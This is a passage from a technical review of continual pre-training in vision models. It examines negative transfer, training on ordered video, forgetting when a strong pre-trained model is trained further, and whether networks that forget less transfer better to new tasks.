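Averages over many datasets can hide losses on particular ones. Hu and colleagues found a clear case in Oxford Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. Of the four distant-class chunks, only chunk A contained many relevant classes, such as French bulldogs and Persian cats. When the network trained on the chunks in the order D, A, B, C, its accuracy on Pets fell during training on B and C.

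The jointly trained network also got worse when Hu and colleagues added B and C. It still had all the images from A, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the drop. This is an example of negative transfer, in which training on unrelated data makes a model worse at a particular task. The effect was larger in the supervised networks than in the label-free ones.

Hu and colleagues do not explain how the extra images did harm, but the contrastive loss suggests a possible mechanism. MoCo-v2 trains a network to match two views of the same image among many other images. If the others are mostly cats and dogs, the network needs features that capture small differences between breeds, but coarser features are usually enough if most of them are vehicles and buildings. This would also explain why the sequential network was slightly better than the joint one right after chunk A, since it had trained on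 A alone, while the joint network had been trained to tell the animals in A apart from the images in D as well.

Negative transfer makes forgetting harder to measure. In an invented example, two networks both have 80% accuracy on Pets after chunk A. After two more chunks, the joint network falls to 76% and the sequential one to 70%. The sequential network has lost 10 points, but it would have lost about 4 of them even with the old data still available, so only the other 6 can be due to training in sequence. In the actual experiments, the label-free sequential network with MAS and replay did about as well on Pets as the joint one, so these methods removed roughly the part of the loss due to training in sequence.

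In the experiment by Galashov and colleagues, by contrast, the artefacts themselves did little harm to accuracy on Pets. A network that started from the animal-trained weights lost no accuracy there when it then trained on animals and artefacts together, but it did when it trained on artefacts alone, so the loss came mainly from the absence of animals. Hu and colleagues used a different label-free method, test and training schedule, so it is hard to say how common each kind of loss is. Whether transferable features accumulate depends on the target dataset, since the same training on artefacts helped with scenes and hurt with pets.

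### Learning from continuous video

Hu and colleagues shuffled the images within each chunk, so every training batch was varied. A robot's camera would supply thousands of nearly identical frames in a row. *I Have a Stream* (Martinović, Knobel and Asano, 2026) trains vision transformers on such data from random weights. The main video is a 12-hour walk through London. The network sees the frames in order, without a long-term store of old ones, and each batch is a window that slides forward along the video. The paper evaluates the networks mainly by fine-tuning the whole backbone.

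The table gives results for a small vision transformer. ImageNet scores are the percentage of images classified correctly. Cityscapes (street scenes) and ADE20K require a label for every pixel. Their scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, with a maximum of 100.

| Pre-training | ImageNet | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 47.7 | 16.7 |
| MoCo v3, video in order | 68.7 | 52.0 | 19.4 |
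| DINO, video in order | 72.7 | 53.2 | 23.9 |
| MAE, video in order | 77.1 | 61.3 | 23.9 |
| StreamMAE, video in order | 77.5 | 63.8 | 26.1 |
| MAE, same video shuffled | 77.0 | 63.5 | 25.9 |

MAE was the best of the three standard methods, though DINO equalled it on ADE20K. MoCo v3 did worse on ImageNet than no pre-training, whereas MoCo-v2 reached near parity in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. This is probably because a contrastive loss pushes apart different images in a batch, and here those images were often nearly identical. MAE reconstructs each image separately, so it avoids this problem. The robustness of contrastive training in the earlier experiments therefore depended on varied batches. Masip and colleagues warn more generally that findings about one family of label-free methods may not hold for another.

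Martinović and colleagues also tested which property of video causes the difficulty for MAE. They shuffled ImageNet once, then fed it to the network through the same kind of sliding window, so consecutive batches overlapped almost completely but the images within each batch were varied. The small network reached 77.4% on ImageNet, the same as with ordinary training, so overlap between batches did not reduce accuracy. They conclude that near-duplicates within a batch cause the problem. To address it, they propose StreamMAE, which keeps the MAE loss but varies colours more strongly, skips most frames in each batch, randomly skips layers during training and favours crops where something is moving. With StreamMAE, training on the video in order matched training on the shuffled video.

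The study also compares frozen and fine-tuned backbones more cleanly than the detection test of Hu and colleagues does. The table shows how far ordinary MAE training on ordered video fell behind MAE training on the shuffled video. The attentive probe keeps the backbone frozen.

| | ImageNet, attentive probe | ImageNet, fine-tuning | Cityscapes, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 6.6 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
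| ViT-B | 9.1 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images nearly erased a difference of six to nine points. On Cityscapes, which has far fewer labelled images, a difference remained after fine-tuning, and it was large for ViT-B. How much the network can relearn from the new task's labels therefore matters more than the choice between freezing and fine-tuning by itself. The T9 results in Yoon and colleagues warrant caution because the fine-tuning set there was also large.

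StreamMAE improved on all three benchmarks when it was trained on longer video. With 95 hours of video instead of 12, ViT-B's score rose from 69.0 to 74.0 on Cityscapes and from 32.7 to 36.5 on ADE20K. Martinović and colleagues also tested whether such gains came from new scenes or from longer training, which Yoon and colleagues did not do.

| ViT-B pre-training | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
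| 12 hours of video, once | 69.0 | 32.7 |
| The same 12 hours, four times | 71.7 | 33.9 |
| 50 hours of video, once | 73.8 | 35.6 |

Repeating the same video accounted for 2.7 of the 4.8 points gained on Cityscapes and 1.2 of the 2.9 gained on ADE20K. New scenes accounted for the rest, so both explanations are partly right. But extra training steps did not always help. Sampling the 12-hour video four times as densely gave the network more steps on near-identical frames, and its Cityscapes score fell from 69.0 to 65.2.

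These gains show that new video helps, but they don't show that the network kept what it learned from the early hours. A network trained only on the later videos for the same total time might have done as well. Martinović and colleagues found a possible sign of loss when they averaged the weights of four copies saved during the 95-hour run. The averaged network scored 75.5 on Cityscapes, against 74.0 for the final one, and they suggest that the earlier copies retained complementary information. But they trained with a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights fluctuating until the end, and averaging can improve a network just by smoothing out those fluctuations.

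## Continual pre-training that starts from a strong model

Most of the training sequences above began with random weights. Starting from a network already trained on all of ImageNet is a harder test of whether transferable features accumulate, because the network has general features to lose. It is also more realistic, since people who train a vision model on their own images usually start from a downloaded one.

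### ImageNet models trained further on plants and animals

In the vision experiments of *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues took models pre-trained on ImageNet and continued training them on iNaturalist in five steps, with no protection against forgetting. ResNet101 (a convolutional network) and a 12-block ViT trained with labels throughout. BEiT, a transformer of the same depth, used masked image modelling, in which it predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of the patch's pixels. A separate, fixed encoder supplies the codes.

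After each step, they tested the models on CORe50, a dataset of household objects, because they wanted a test closer to the original training data than iNaturalist's plants and animals. None of the models had trained on CORe50, so a fall in accuracy means that a model transfers less well, not that it has forgotten particular classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Fine-tuning: before | After step 1 | After step 5 | Linear probe: before | After step 1 | After step 5 |
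|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 (supervised) | 94.7 | 89.9 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 62.0 | 22.0 |
| ViT, 12 blocks (supervised) | 90.6 | 90.3 | 77.4 | 91.9 | 79.4 | 48.3 |
| BEiT, 12 blocks (masked) | 90.2 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 52.8 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| ViT, 24 blocks (supervised) | 93.0 | 91.5 | 87.7 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 68.3 |
| BEiT, 24 blocks (masked) | 90.4 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 52.0 | 56.7 | 56.8 |

All three supervised models became harder to fine-tune on a held-out task, whereas the supervised network of Yoon and colleagues became easier to fine-tune. One likely reason is that the three models started out stronger. Another is that T9 contained the same kind of photographs as the tasks before it, while household objects have little in common with plants and animals. Whatever the reason, supervised continual training does not always accumulate transferable features.

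BEiT was much more stable, but its probe accuracy was low from the start. Even after losing 44 points, the 12-block ViT was only four points behind BEiT on the probe, and the 24-block ViT was still well ahead of the BEiT of its size. As a frozen backbone, a damaged supervised model could therefore be as good as an undamaged masked one.

It is also unclear how much BEiT learned from iNaturalist. Cossu and colleagues point out that a model can avoid forgetting by hardly changing. They checked that their language models had improved on the new domain, but they did not check this for their vision models. BEiT also predicted codes from the same fixed encoder before and during the stream, so its kind of target stayed the same while the images changed. The supervised models, however, had to separate a new set of classes. That difference could account for much of BEiT's stability.

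Fine-tuning for only one epoch revealed larger losses because it left less time for relearning. Accuracy after one epoch fell from 94.3% to 57.6% for ResNet101, from 90.6% to 75.7% for the smaller ViT and from 82.5% to 77.1% for the smaller BEiT. Since BEiT lost more than five points on this test, Cossu and colleagues are too generous when they write that one epoch is enough for it to recover its original performance.

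They also conclude that model depth matters little. Yet the 24-block ViT lost less than the 12-block one, both after fine-tuning (5.2 points against 13.1) and on the probe (14 against 44). They mention the smaller loss but note that the large model's fine-tuning was unstable, with accuracy usually peaking after one epoch and then dropping. In the 2024 journal version, they state more firmly that the pre-training objective is the most important factor. This may well be right, but for vision the conclusion is based on one masked method and one test dataset, with no error bars.

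### Where in the network the change happens

To locate the change, Cossu and colleagues used CKA, the 0-to-1 similarity score that Hu and colleagues also used, to compare each final network's layers with the original's. The lower layers remained similar in all the models. In the final layers, similarity fell sharply for ResNet and ViT but stayed high for BEiT. They conclude that continual pre-training mainly changes the upper layers, and that large changes there are enough to harm performance on CORe50.

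Fine-tuning can readjust the upper layers, and it repaired a good part of the damage. The 12-block ViT lost 44 points on the probe but only 13 after fine-tuning. The remaining loss suggests that CORe50's labels were not enough to relearn what the upper layers had lost, or that the lower layers had changed in ways CKA does not register. Merlin and colleagues caution, based on their study of fine-tuned transformers, that representation similarity does not faithfully indicate the effects of pre-training. Poor optimisation may also have contributed, since even the original ViT scored slightly lower after fine-tuning than with a probe.

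### A strong start lost on nearly the same images

This kind of loss can occur even when the new data closely resemble the old. Hess and colleagues repeated their MiniImageNet experiment with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet-1K. MiniImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the new tasks contained almost the same kind of photographs, though at a lower resolution. The network's features suited the tasks well at first but quickly lost this generality. Its probe accuracy then followed the same pattern of gains and losses as in networks that had started from random weights.

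Hess and colleagues suggest that no single task in the sequence could teach those features again. In one of their random splits, the first task consists of black-footed ferrets, upright pianos, white wolves, snorkels and slot machines. A network can tell these apart with fairly coarse features such as fur, water and keyboards. It needs much finer features to tell apart all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many similar dog breeds. Every task renews the features for edges and common textures, but a fine distinction that was useful for hundreds of classes may not be needed for any particular five.

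This explanation fits their other results, but they offer it as an untested hypothesis. One test would be to train the same pre-trained network on larger tasks of 100 or 250 classes, which should preserve more of its features if the explanation is right. Davari and colleagues found mild loss after training on 200 bird species, which is consistent with the explanation, but the small size of that dataset could also be the reason.

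The learning rate may be just as important. Hess and colleagues started from pre-trained weights instead of random ones but otherwise kept their usual settings, including the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. Even if the updates pointed in random directions, a weight would drift by roughly 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03, over the 1,000 or so steps of one task. That is about the size of a typical weight in such a network, so a single task could substantially rewrite the pre-trained features.

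Training the backbone more slowly can greatly improve performance. *SLCA* (2023) argues that earlier studies greatly underestimated sequential fine-tuning of pre-trained transformers because they used one learning rate, such as 0.005, for both the backbone and the classifier. A much lower rate for the backbone improved performance by more than 40% on difficult benchmarks made from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. *SLCA++* (2024), a follow-up, gives the rates as 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.01 for the classifier.

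Part of that improvement could come from better-aligned heads, but *SLCA* also found that linear-probe accuracy tended to rise as the network learned more tasks. This is close to the opposite of what Hess and colleagues observed. The two studies differ in architecture and pre-training as well as learning rate, and the same learning rate has different effects with different optimisers. Repeating the MiniImageNet experiment with a much lower learning rate for the backbone would still be an easy way to test whether the pre-trained features were bound to disappear.

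### Training small added modules instead of the whole network

Freezing the original weights and training only small added modules, called adapters, limits the change more directly. Ebouky, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training*, place an adapter after every attention layer of a small vision transformer. If x is the vector that enters the adapter, the output is

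x′ = x + s · ReLU(xA)B

The matrix A compresses the vector, ReLU sets negative entries to zero, B expands the result to the original length, and s scales it. If the added term is zero, the network computes exactly what it did before.

The GLARE study started from a model pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, using a method called UDI. It then trained the adapters with its own label-free objective, GLARE, which matches the features of two views of an image at the level of the whole image, its regions and its patches. The new data were 2,522 satellite photographs from the LoveDA dataset. To check for forgetting, the study fine-tuned the resulting model on three segmentation (pixel-labelling) datasets. The scores measure overlap, as in the video experiments above.

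| | ADE20K | Pascal Context | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 49.2 | 74.7 |
| After UDI on satellite images | 41.1 | 48.8 | 75.2 |
| After GLARE on satellite images | 41.3 | 49.0 | 75.0 |

Ebouky and colleagues conclude that the model kept or improved its earlier performance, which is roughly right, although its Pascal Context score fell slightly. But the model had not pre-trained on any of these three datasets, so the test measures whether it still transfers to ordinary photographs, not whether it retains what it learned from old data. The test is more informative than most fine-tuning tests because a network with random weights scored only 10.0, 19.0 and 42.4 on the same datasets, so relearning from the labels cannot explain the high scores. However, the model learned little from the satellite images, since its score on LoveDA itself rose only from 50.9 to 51.5.

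The LoveDA scores also show that training only the adapters does not guarantee a good result. The table compares this with training all the weights, for different label-free objectives.

| Original model → further training | Before | All weights | Adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDI → UDI | 50.9 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| UDI → FLSL | 50.9 | 50.9 | 49.0 |
| UDI → GLARE | 50.9 | 12.7 | 51.5 |
| DINO → DINO | 50.3 | 28.7 | 28.4 |

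Updating every weight with GLARE left the model worse than a network with random weights, which scored 29.8. Adapters prevented this, but they did not help a DINO model that continued training with its own objective, whose score dropped by about 22 points with or without them. Using GLARE instead of DINO, with adapters, gave 50.6. These scores are on the new domain, so a bad combination of objective and training method can make a strong model worse even on the data it is adapting to. The results also count against the idea that label-free training is safe in itself.

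A common alternative, LoRA, adds a low-rank matrix to the network's existing weight matrices. The rank limits how many directions the update can use. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024) found that a lower rank generally meant less forgetting in vision transformers trained on one specialised task after another. The affected ImageNet classes were those related to the new task, such as sports cars and trucks when the new dataset consisted of cars.

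That seems to conflict with Hess and colleagues' explanation, under which features unrelated to the new task should be the most likely to be forgotten. Both could be true if training on cars shifts the features of all vehicles without making them less separable, while unrelated features are gradually lost. Distinguishing these cases would require training new linear heads for both groups of classes.

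Forgetting depends on which directions the update uses, as well as how many. *Least but not Last* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a strong model pre-trained without labels, on several datasets. With ordinary LoRA, forgetting of ImageNet ranged from about 5 to 29 points and was worst after training on textures. Building the update from intermediate principal components of the original weights reduced forgetting after training on textures from 28.7 to 10.8 points, while accuracy on the new task hardly changed (86.4% and 86.0%). So at least some of the forgetting was not necessary for learning the task.

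### Keeping a task but losing its breadth

A strong model is valuable partly because it works under conditions that its latest training data do not cover, and tests on familiar images can miss the loss of this breadth. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) continued training DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K, which made the model better at segmenting ImageNet pictures but worse on PASCAL VOC, another set of everyday photographs. Broader pre-training does not always prevent this loss. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that, after fine-tuning on small datasets, models pre-trained on the largest web collections can be less robust than models pre-trained on smaller, curated ones.

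The clearest example comes from robotics. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) studied Pi0, a pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Pi0 learned four series of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, while replaying 1,000 stored frames from each earlier task. Under the original conditions, the success rate on old tasks changed by less than four percentage points on average in every series.

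Ruiz and colleagues then repeated the old tasks with changes such as different lighting, camera angles, backgrounds or wording. The robot succeeded less often under these changes even right after learning a task. As it learned further tasks, its success rate under these changes fell by another 16 to 48 points on average, depending on the series, and often reached almost zero after one or two more tasks. The stored frames came only from the original conditions, so replay may have protected the tasks only in those conditions. Other work on replay usually tests old tasks on the same kind of images as the stored ones, so it would not detect such a loss.

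The vision encoder seems not to have been the main problem, since its features, compared by CKA, drifted almost equally under familiar and changed conditions, with a gap of at most 0.02. The gap was largest in the part of the model that produces movements. That part was trained with LoRA, while all of the vision encoder's weights could change, so low-rank updates did not ensure stability here.

Linear probes could also still recover much of the information about the scene. Probes trained under the original conditions located objects poorly under changed ones, but probes trained under the changed conditions usually did better. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the features were misaligned rather than lost. However, successful probes do not show that the model retained the information from earlier training. The collapse in success rates is not direct evidence that visual features disappeared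 either, because those rates reflect the whole system. The study also covers only one model with one random seed.

Further training can appear to help or hurt on the same dataset, depending on the test. After further training of a DINOv2 model on radio-astronomy images, *STRADAViT* (2026) found a lower average linear-probe score on one galaxy dataset but a higher score after fine-tuning. The experiment was small, but it is another reason to report both tests.

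A strong model is least likely to forget when training changes its backbone slowly or in few directions, and when the objective does not force it to reorganise its features. These conditions can also limit learning, so low forgetting means little without a measured gain on the new data. *SLCA* comes closest to showing both low forgetting and such a gain, since slower training improved overall performance while probe accuracy tended to rise. But the robot results show that success on the tasks in a sequence does not mean the model has kept its original breadth.

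## Whether models that forget less transfer better

In *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared methods that reduce forgetting and found that the networks that forgot least were usually the best at learning the next task from a few labelled images. This is the opposite of what we would expect if continual learners gained general features because they easily forget task-specific ones, as Yoon and colleagues suggest in their abstract. In that case, reducing forgetting should make a network transfer worse.

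### Measuring forward transfer

Forward transfer is the benefit that earlier tasks bring to a later one. Many studies measure it by learning accuracy, the accuracy on a task right after training on it. Chen and colleagues object that this measure disadvantages methods designed to reduce forgetting. EWC, for example, penalizes weight changes even while the network learns the new task, so learning accuracy can fall even if the network started with excellent features.

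In their own results on ImageNet split into 100 tasks, replay halved forgetting but lowered learning accuracy from 72.2% to 69.7%. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, learning accuracy was between 81.0% and 82.4% for every method, so reducing forgetting does not always conflict with it. They also wrongly attribute this measure to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who measure forward transfer by accuracy on a task before the network has trained on it.

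Chen and colleagues instead test the features separately from the continual training. After task j, they freeze a copy of the backbone, train a new linear head on k labelled images per class from task j + 1 (with k from 5 to 100), and measure accuracy on that task's test images. They then discard the head and begin normal training on task j + 1. Probe-based measures of forward transfer are still used, for example in *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026).

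Let a(i, j) be output accuracy on task j after training on task i, and let pⱼ be the k-shot probe accuracy on task j + 1 after training on task j. For N tasks, the two measures are

Fᵢ = [1/(i − 1)] · Σ [a(i, j) − a(j, j)], summed over all tasks j before i

average forgetting = (F₂ + … + F_N) / (N − 1)

average forward transfer = (p₁ + … + p_{N−1}) / (N − 1)

In this invented example with three tasks, the entries marked "probe" are k-shot accuracies and the others are output accuracies.

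| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | 60 (probe) | |
| After task 2 | 80 | 88 | 66 (probe) |
| After task 3 | 70 | 78 | 85 |

After task 2, forgetting is 80 − 90 = −10. After task 3, it is the average of 70 − 90 and 78 − 88, which is −15. Average forgetting is therefore −12.5. Average forward transfer is (60 + 66)/2 = 63, but we can't tell from this average alone whether transfer improves along the sequence, as it does here from 60 to 66.

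Chen and colleagues write of "less forgetful representations", but they measure forgetting with the old heads, so mismatched heads count as forgetting too.

### Comparing the methods

The experiments used a ResNet-50 and six sequences of tasks. Split CIFAR-10 has five tasks of two classes, and Split CIFAR-100 has 20 tasks of five. A second version of CIFAR-100 has five tasks, each with one class from each of 20 broader categories (superclasses). Split ImageNet has 100 tasks of ten classes, with small images. CLEAR10 and CLEAR100 each have ten tasks with the same classes, and each task contains photographs from a different year, from 2005 to 2014.

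Chen and colleagues compared plain sequential training with several methods that keep old data. Replay trains on 5 to 50 stored images per class, depending on the dataset. AGEM stores the same number but uses them only to correct each update, so that the average loss on them should not rise. Multitask training and FOMAML keep all the old data. Multitask training trains on it alongside the new task, while FOMAML trains the network so that a few updates on some images of a task improve its performance on other images of that task.

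The table gives average forgetting, in percentage points, for networks that started from random weights. Positive values mean that old tasks improved.

| | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split ImageNet | CLEAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −28.2 | −25.8 | −54.6 | +5.1 |
| AGEM | −13.8 | −18.7 | −50.5 | +4.9 |
| Replay | −9.2 | −9.4 | −27.6 | +5.5 |
| Multitask | −3.9 | −9.4 | −16.8 | +8.7 |
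| FOMAML | −0.8 | −3.1 | −10.6 | +9.2 |

Most of the forward-transfer results appear only in bar charts. Chen and colleagues report that FOMAML and multitask training transferred best, and that the other methods ranked in roughly the same order as they did for forgetting. They also calculated rank correlations between forgetting and transfer, using five runs of each method. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the runs from least to most forgetting gives the same order as ranking them from best to worst transfer. Of the 33 correlations they report for linear probes, 26 are above 0.5.

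In the appendix, they fine-tuned the whole network on the same few images instead of using a probe. The table gives the correlations for 20 images per class.

| | Random start, probe | Random start, fine-tuning | Pre-trained start, probe | Pre-trained start, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
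| CLEAR10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| CLEAR100 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Split ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested |

The association is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that reduced forgetting caused the better transfer. The two best methods could train on all the old data at every step, and more varied training data can improve features even when the network wouldn't otherwise have forgotten anything. Runs of the same method also tend to give similar results, so the correlations rest on only a few distinct cases.

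CLEAR provides even less evidence about the cost of forgetting, because when networks started from random weights, every method got better at classifying photographs from earlier years. A network with better features for the classes will do better on both earlier and later photographs.

A small test of EWC avoids the problem of extra data, because EWC stores no images. On Split CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, EWC reduced forgetting from −32.1 to −22.0. Accuracy on the next task rose from 71.6% to 74.3% with ten labelled images per class, and from 79.1% to 82.0% with 100. A simpler penalty, which treats all weights as equally important, fell between plain training and EWC on every measure. The confidence intervals for plain training and EWC overlap for accuracy on the next task, but not for forgetting. The test is therefore only modest evidence of better transfer, though it is more relevant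 than the comparison with FOMAML.

### The exception among pre-trained models

Chen and colleagues added one more method, LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), when they started from an ImageNet model. LP-FT first trains the new task's head on a frozen backbone, then trains both together, so the backbone never receives updates from an untrained head.

LP-FT transferred better than FOMAML and multitask training, although Chen and colleagues describe it as more forgetful than both. Their printed figures show a smaller exception to the pattern that models that forget less transfer better. On Split CIFAR-10, average forgetting was −3.4 for LP-FT, −1.4 for FOMAML and −4.8 for multitask training. On Split CIFAR-100, LP-FT and FOMAML were nearly equal at −4.5 and −4.4, and multitask training was at −7.9.

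They explain the exception by also testing the networks on ImageNet, where LP-FT had kept more of its original accuracy than the other methods. They conclude that the general rule still holds if ImageNet counts as an earlier task. This is reasonable, since ImageNet was the first and by far the largest dataset the network had learned. But they added it to the comparison only after the original measure had failed to predict the best method.

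The lower learning rate may be a simpler explanation for why LP-FT kept so much. Chen and colleagues trained it at 0.001 and every other method at 0.01, because those rates gave the best learning accuracy. *SLCA* found a similar benefit from training a pre-trained backbone at a low learning rate. LP-FT still learned the new tasks at the lower rate, with a learning accuracy of 90.3% on Split CIFAR-100, against 89.6% for plain training. These results support keeping a strong model's features, but they can't separate the effect of training the head first from that of the lower learning rate.

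### Diverse and discriminative features

Chen and colleagues suggest that less forgetful networks transfer better because their features are more diverse and separate classes more easily. They test this by passing the next task's test images through the backbone and computing

diversity = log det(I + αΨᵀΨ) − Σ_c log det(I + α_cΨ_cᵀΨ_c)

The rows of Ψ are the images' feature vectors, and Ψ_c contains only those of class c. I is the identity matrix, and α and α_c adjust for the number of images. Each log-determinant measures how much space a set of vectors fills. The score is high when all the feature vectors together spread over many directions but those of each class stay close together.

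As printed, this formula can never give a positive number, yet every reported score is positive. The actual calculation presumably weighted each class's term by that class's share of the images, as in the measure the formula was adapted from. With that weighting, two cats at (1, 0) and two dogs at (0, 1) give a score of 1.02. The score is 0 if each point has one cat and one dog, because the classes overlap completely, and also if all four images are at the same point.

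The results only partly support the explanation. On Split ImageNet, the score was 272 for plain training, 289 for replay and 306 for FOMAML. Multitask training forgot less than replay but scored only 275. On Split CIFAR-100, all five methods scored between 224 and 226, which is within the variation between runs. With random starts, the rank correlation between forgetting and diversity was positive on all six sequences but clearly significant on only two, CLEAR100 and Split ImageNet.

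Even a strong correlation between the score and the probe would explain little, because both largely measure how well the features separate the next task's classes. Still, the more discriminative features were, if anything, more transferable, which does not fit the view that a network must give up discriminative features to gain transferable ones.

But it matters which classes the features discriminate. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine losses. The losses that gave higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy also separated the ImageNet classes more strongly, but their frozen features usually transferred worse. One of them, cosine softmax, raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9% but lowered linear-probe accuracy on a dataset of car models from 60.3% to 36.7%. After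 fine-tuning, the cosine softmax and cross-entropy networks both classified 91.3% of the cars correctly. The losses had mainly changed the last layers, which fine-tuning can readjust.

Similarly, compressing each training class may remove diversity that other tasks need, according to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025). Yet *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports earlier findings that measures of such compression correlate with transferability when computed on the target dataset. These findings are compatible because compact training classes can be a sign that the final features have become too specialised, whereas compact new classes are easier to classify.

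So frozen features do seem to involve a trade-off between the classes in current training and all others. This gives no reason to expect that losing features of old classes helps with new ones.

### One network over time, or several methods side by side

Yoon and colleagues respond to Chen and colleagues by noting that continually trained features behave differently under fine-tuning and linear probes. This can't fully explain the difference between the two papers, because Chen and colleagues found similar correlations when they fine-tuned the whole network. Yoon and colleagues also object that FOMAML needs stored data and a lot of computation, which is a fair practical criticism.

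Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues followed a network over time and saw old features disappear while transfer improved. Chen and colleagues compared networks and found that those that forget less transfer better. Suppose that over a sequence of tasks, a plainly trained network's accuracy on new tasks rises from 50% to 60%, while that of a network that forgets less rises from 50% to 66%. Both findings would then hold, because forgetting and accumulation can happen together without one causing the other.

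Hess and colleagues found this pattern in a single experiment, where accuracy on the held-out task rose under plain training but rose much more in the ensemble that forgot nothing. They also interpret Chen and colleagues' results as a hint of the same relationship. Yoon and colleagues could hardly have found it in their ImageNet experiment under supervised training, because SI and DER barely changed how much probe accuracy fell on the first task.

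The amount of labelled data may explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Chen and colleagues used at most 100 images per class to test transfer, whereas Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned on about 1,280. With that many images, a network can relearn much of what it has lost, so forgetting less should give a smaller advantage.

### The case that forgetting and transfer are separate

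Zhang and colleagues also compared methods with each other but concluded that representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are "largely separate issues". To test transfer, they fine-tuned the network on held-out tasks with 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 images and averaged the accuracies. They doubled the number of images each time because accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the sample size.

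They first give a theoretical argument. After l tasks, a network's average accuracy on all of them is

(1/l) · accuracy on the latest task + ((l − 1)/l) · average accuracy on the older tasks

The first term depends on how well earlier features helped the network learn a new task. After 20 tasks, this term makes up only 5% of the average. The rest depends on whether the network still classifies images from old tasks correctly. Training a separate network for every task would keep accuracy on old tasks high but provide no earlier features for learning a new one. A network that always trains on the latest five tasks together would have better features for a new task but might fail on older ones.

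These examples show that neither measure determines the other, but the two could still be related in practice, just as taller people usually weigh more even though height does not determine weight.

The experimental results are more informative. The table shows percent accuracy after 18 tasks of ten Tiny-ImageNet classes each. Replay and AGEM stored 2,000 images.

| | Old tasks | New tasks, after fine-tuning |
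|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| EWC (online version) | 33.5 | 58.6 |
| AGEM | 45.3 | 58.9 |
| Replay | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Gating adapters | 45.5 | 61.0 |

Replay improved accuracy on old tasks by 20 points and on new ones by only 1.1, so Zhang and colleagues call the two largely separate. But the methods rank in much the same order on both measures. The rank correlation over all nine settings Zhang and colleagues tested is about 0.9, excluding the adapters, which are their own method. Rank correlations ignore the size of differences, so Chen and colleagues could find a strong association where Zhang and colleagues saw almost no benefit. The EWC test suggests a larger benefit, with transfer improving by nearly three points when forgetting fell by ten, but it used a much easier dataset.

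EWC's result in the table may come from a version that gave old tasks little protection, because Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise accuracy on new tasks.

The gating adapters learn to switch off units that the current task does not need, and training then leaves those units unchanged. Units that stay on can keep improving. The adapters helped new tasks more than replay did, although old-task accuracy stayed almost 15 points lower. On synthetic regression tasks, switching off random units gave only a small benefit, so it matters which units the adapters protect. Preserving useful features therefore seems to help transfer more than preserving correct answers on old tasks, which is mainly what the usual measure of forgetting tracks.

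Protecting old features can also hurt transfer. In the same synthetic tasks, a method called HAT stops later training from changing units that old tasks rely on. Its score on old tasks rose from −0.16 to 1.83 (higher is better), but its score on new tasks fell from 1.98 to 1.10. Over all twelve settings in that experiment, the rank correlation between old-task and new-task scores was about −0.5, so methods that did better on old tasks tended to transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute HAT's poor transfer to features that can't improve after the task in which the model first learned them. PackNet, which also freezes weights, had the same weakness in the experiments of Hess and colleagues.

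Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting differently, based on inconsistency in a model's own predictions, and also find that less forgetting does not always make training more efficient. Chen and colleagues did not include a method that freezes weights for old tasks. Including one would probably have weakened their correlations.

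## How much of the gap to joint training is forgetting

A network trained on one dataset after another usually ends up with worse features than one trained on all the data together. Researchers mostly blame forgetting for this gap. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, a 2026 paper that shares three authors with the MiniImageNet study of Hess and colleagues, estimates how much of the gap would remain if the sequential network forgot nothing. In its main experiments, forgetting accounted for 28% to 55% of the gap.

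### Splitting the gap into three parts

The paper compares four ways of training on data that arrive in chunks. It tests each with a linear probe trained on the labelled images from all the chunks.

- Plain sequential training: one network trains on each chunk in turn and never returns to earlier ones.
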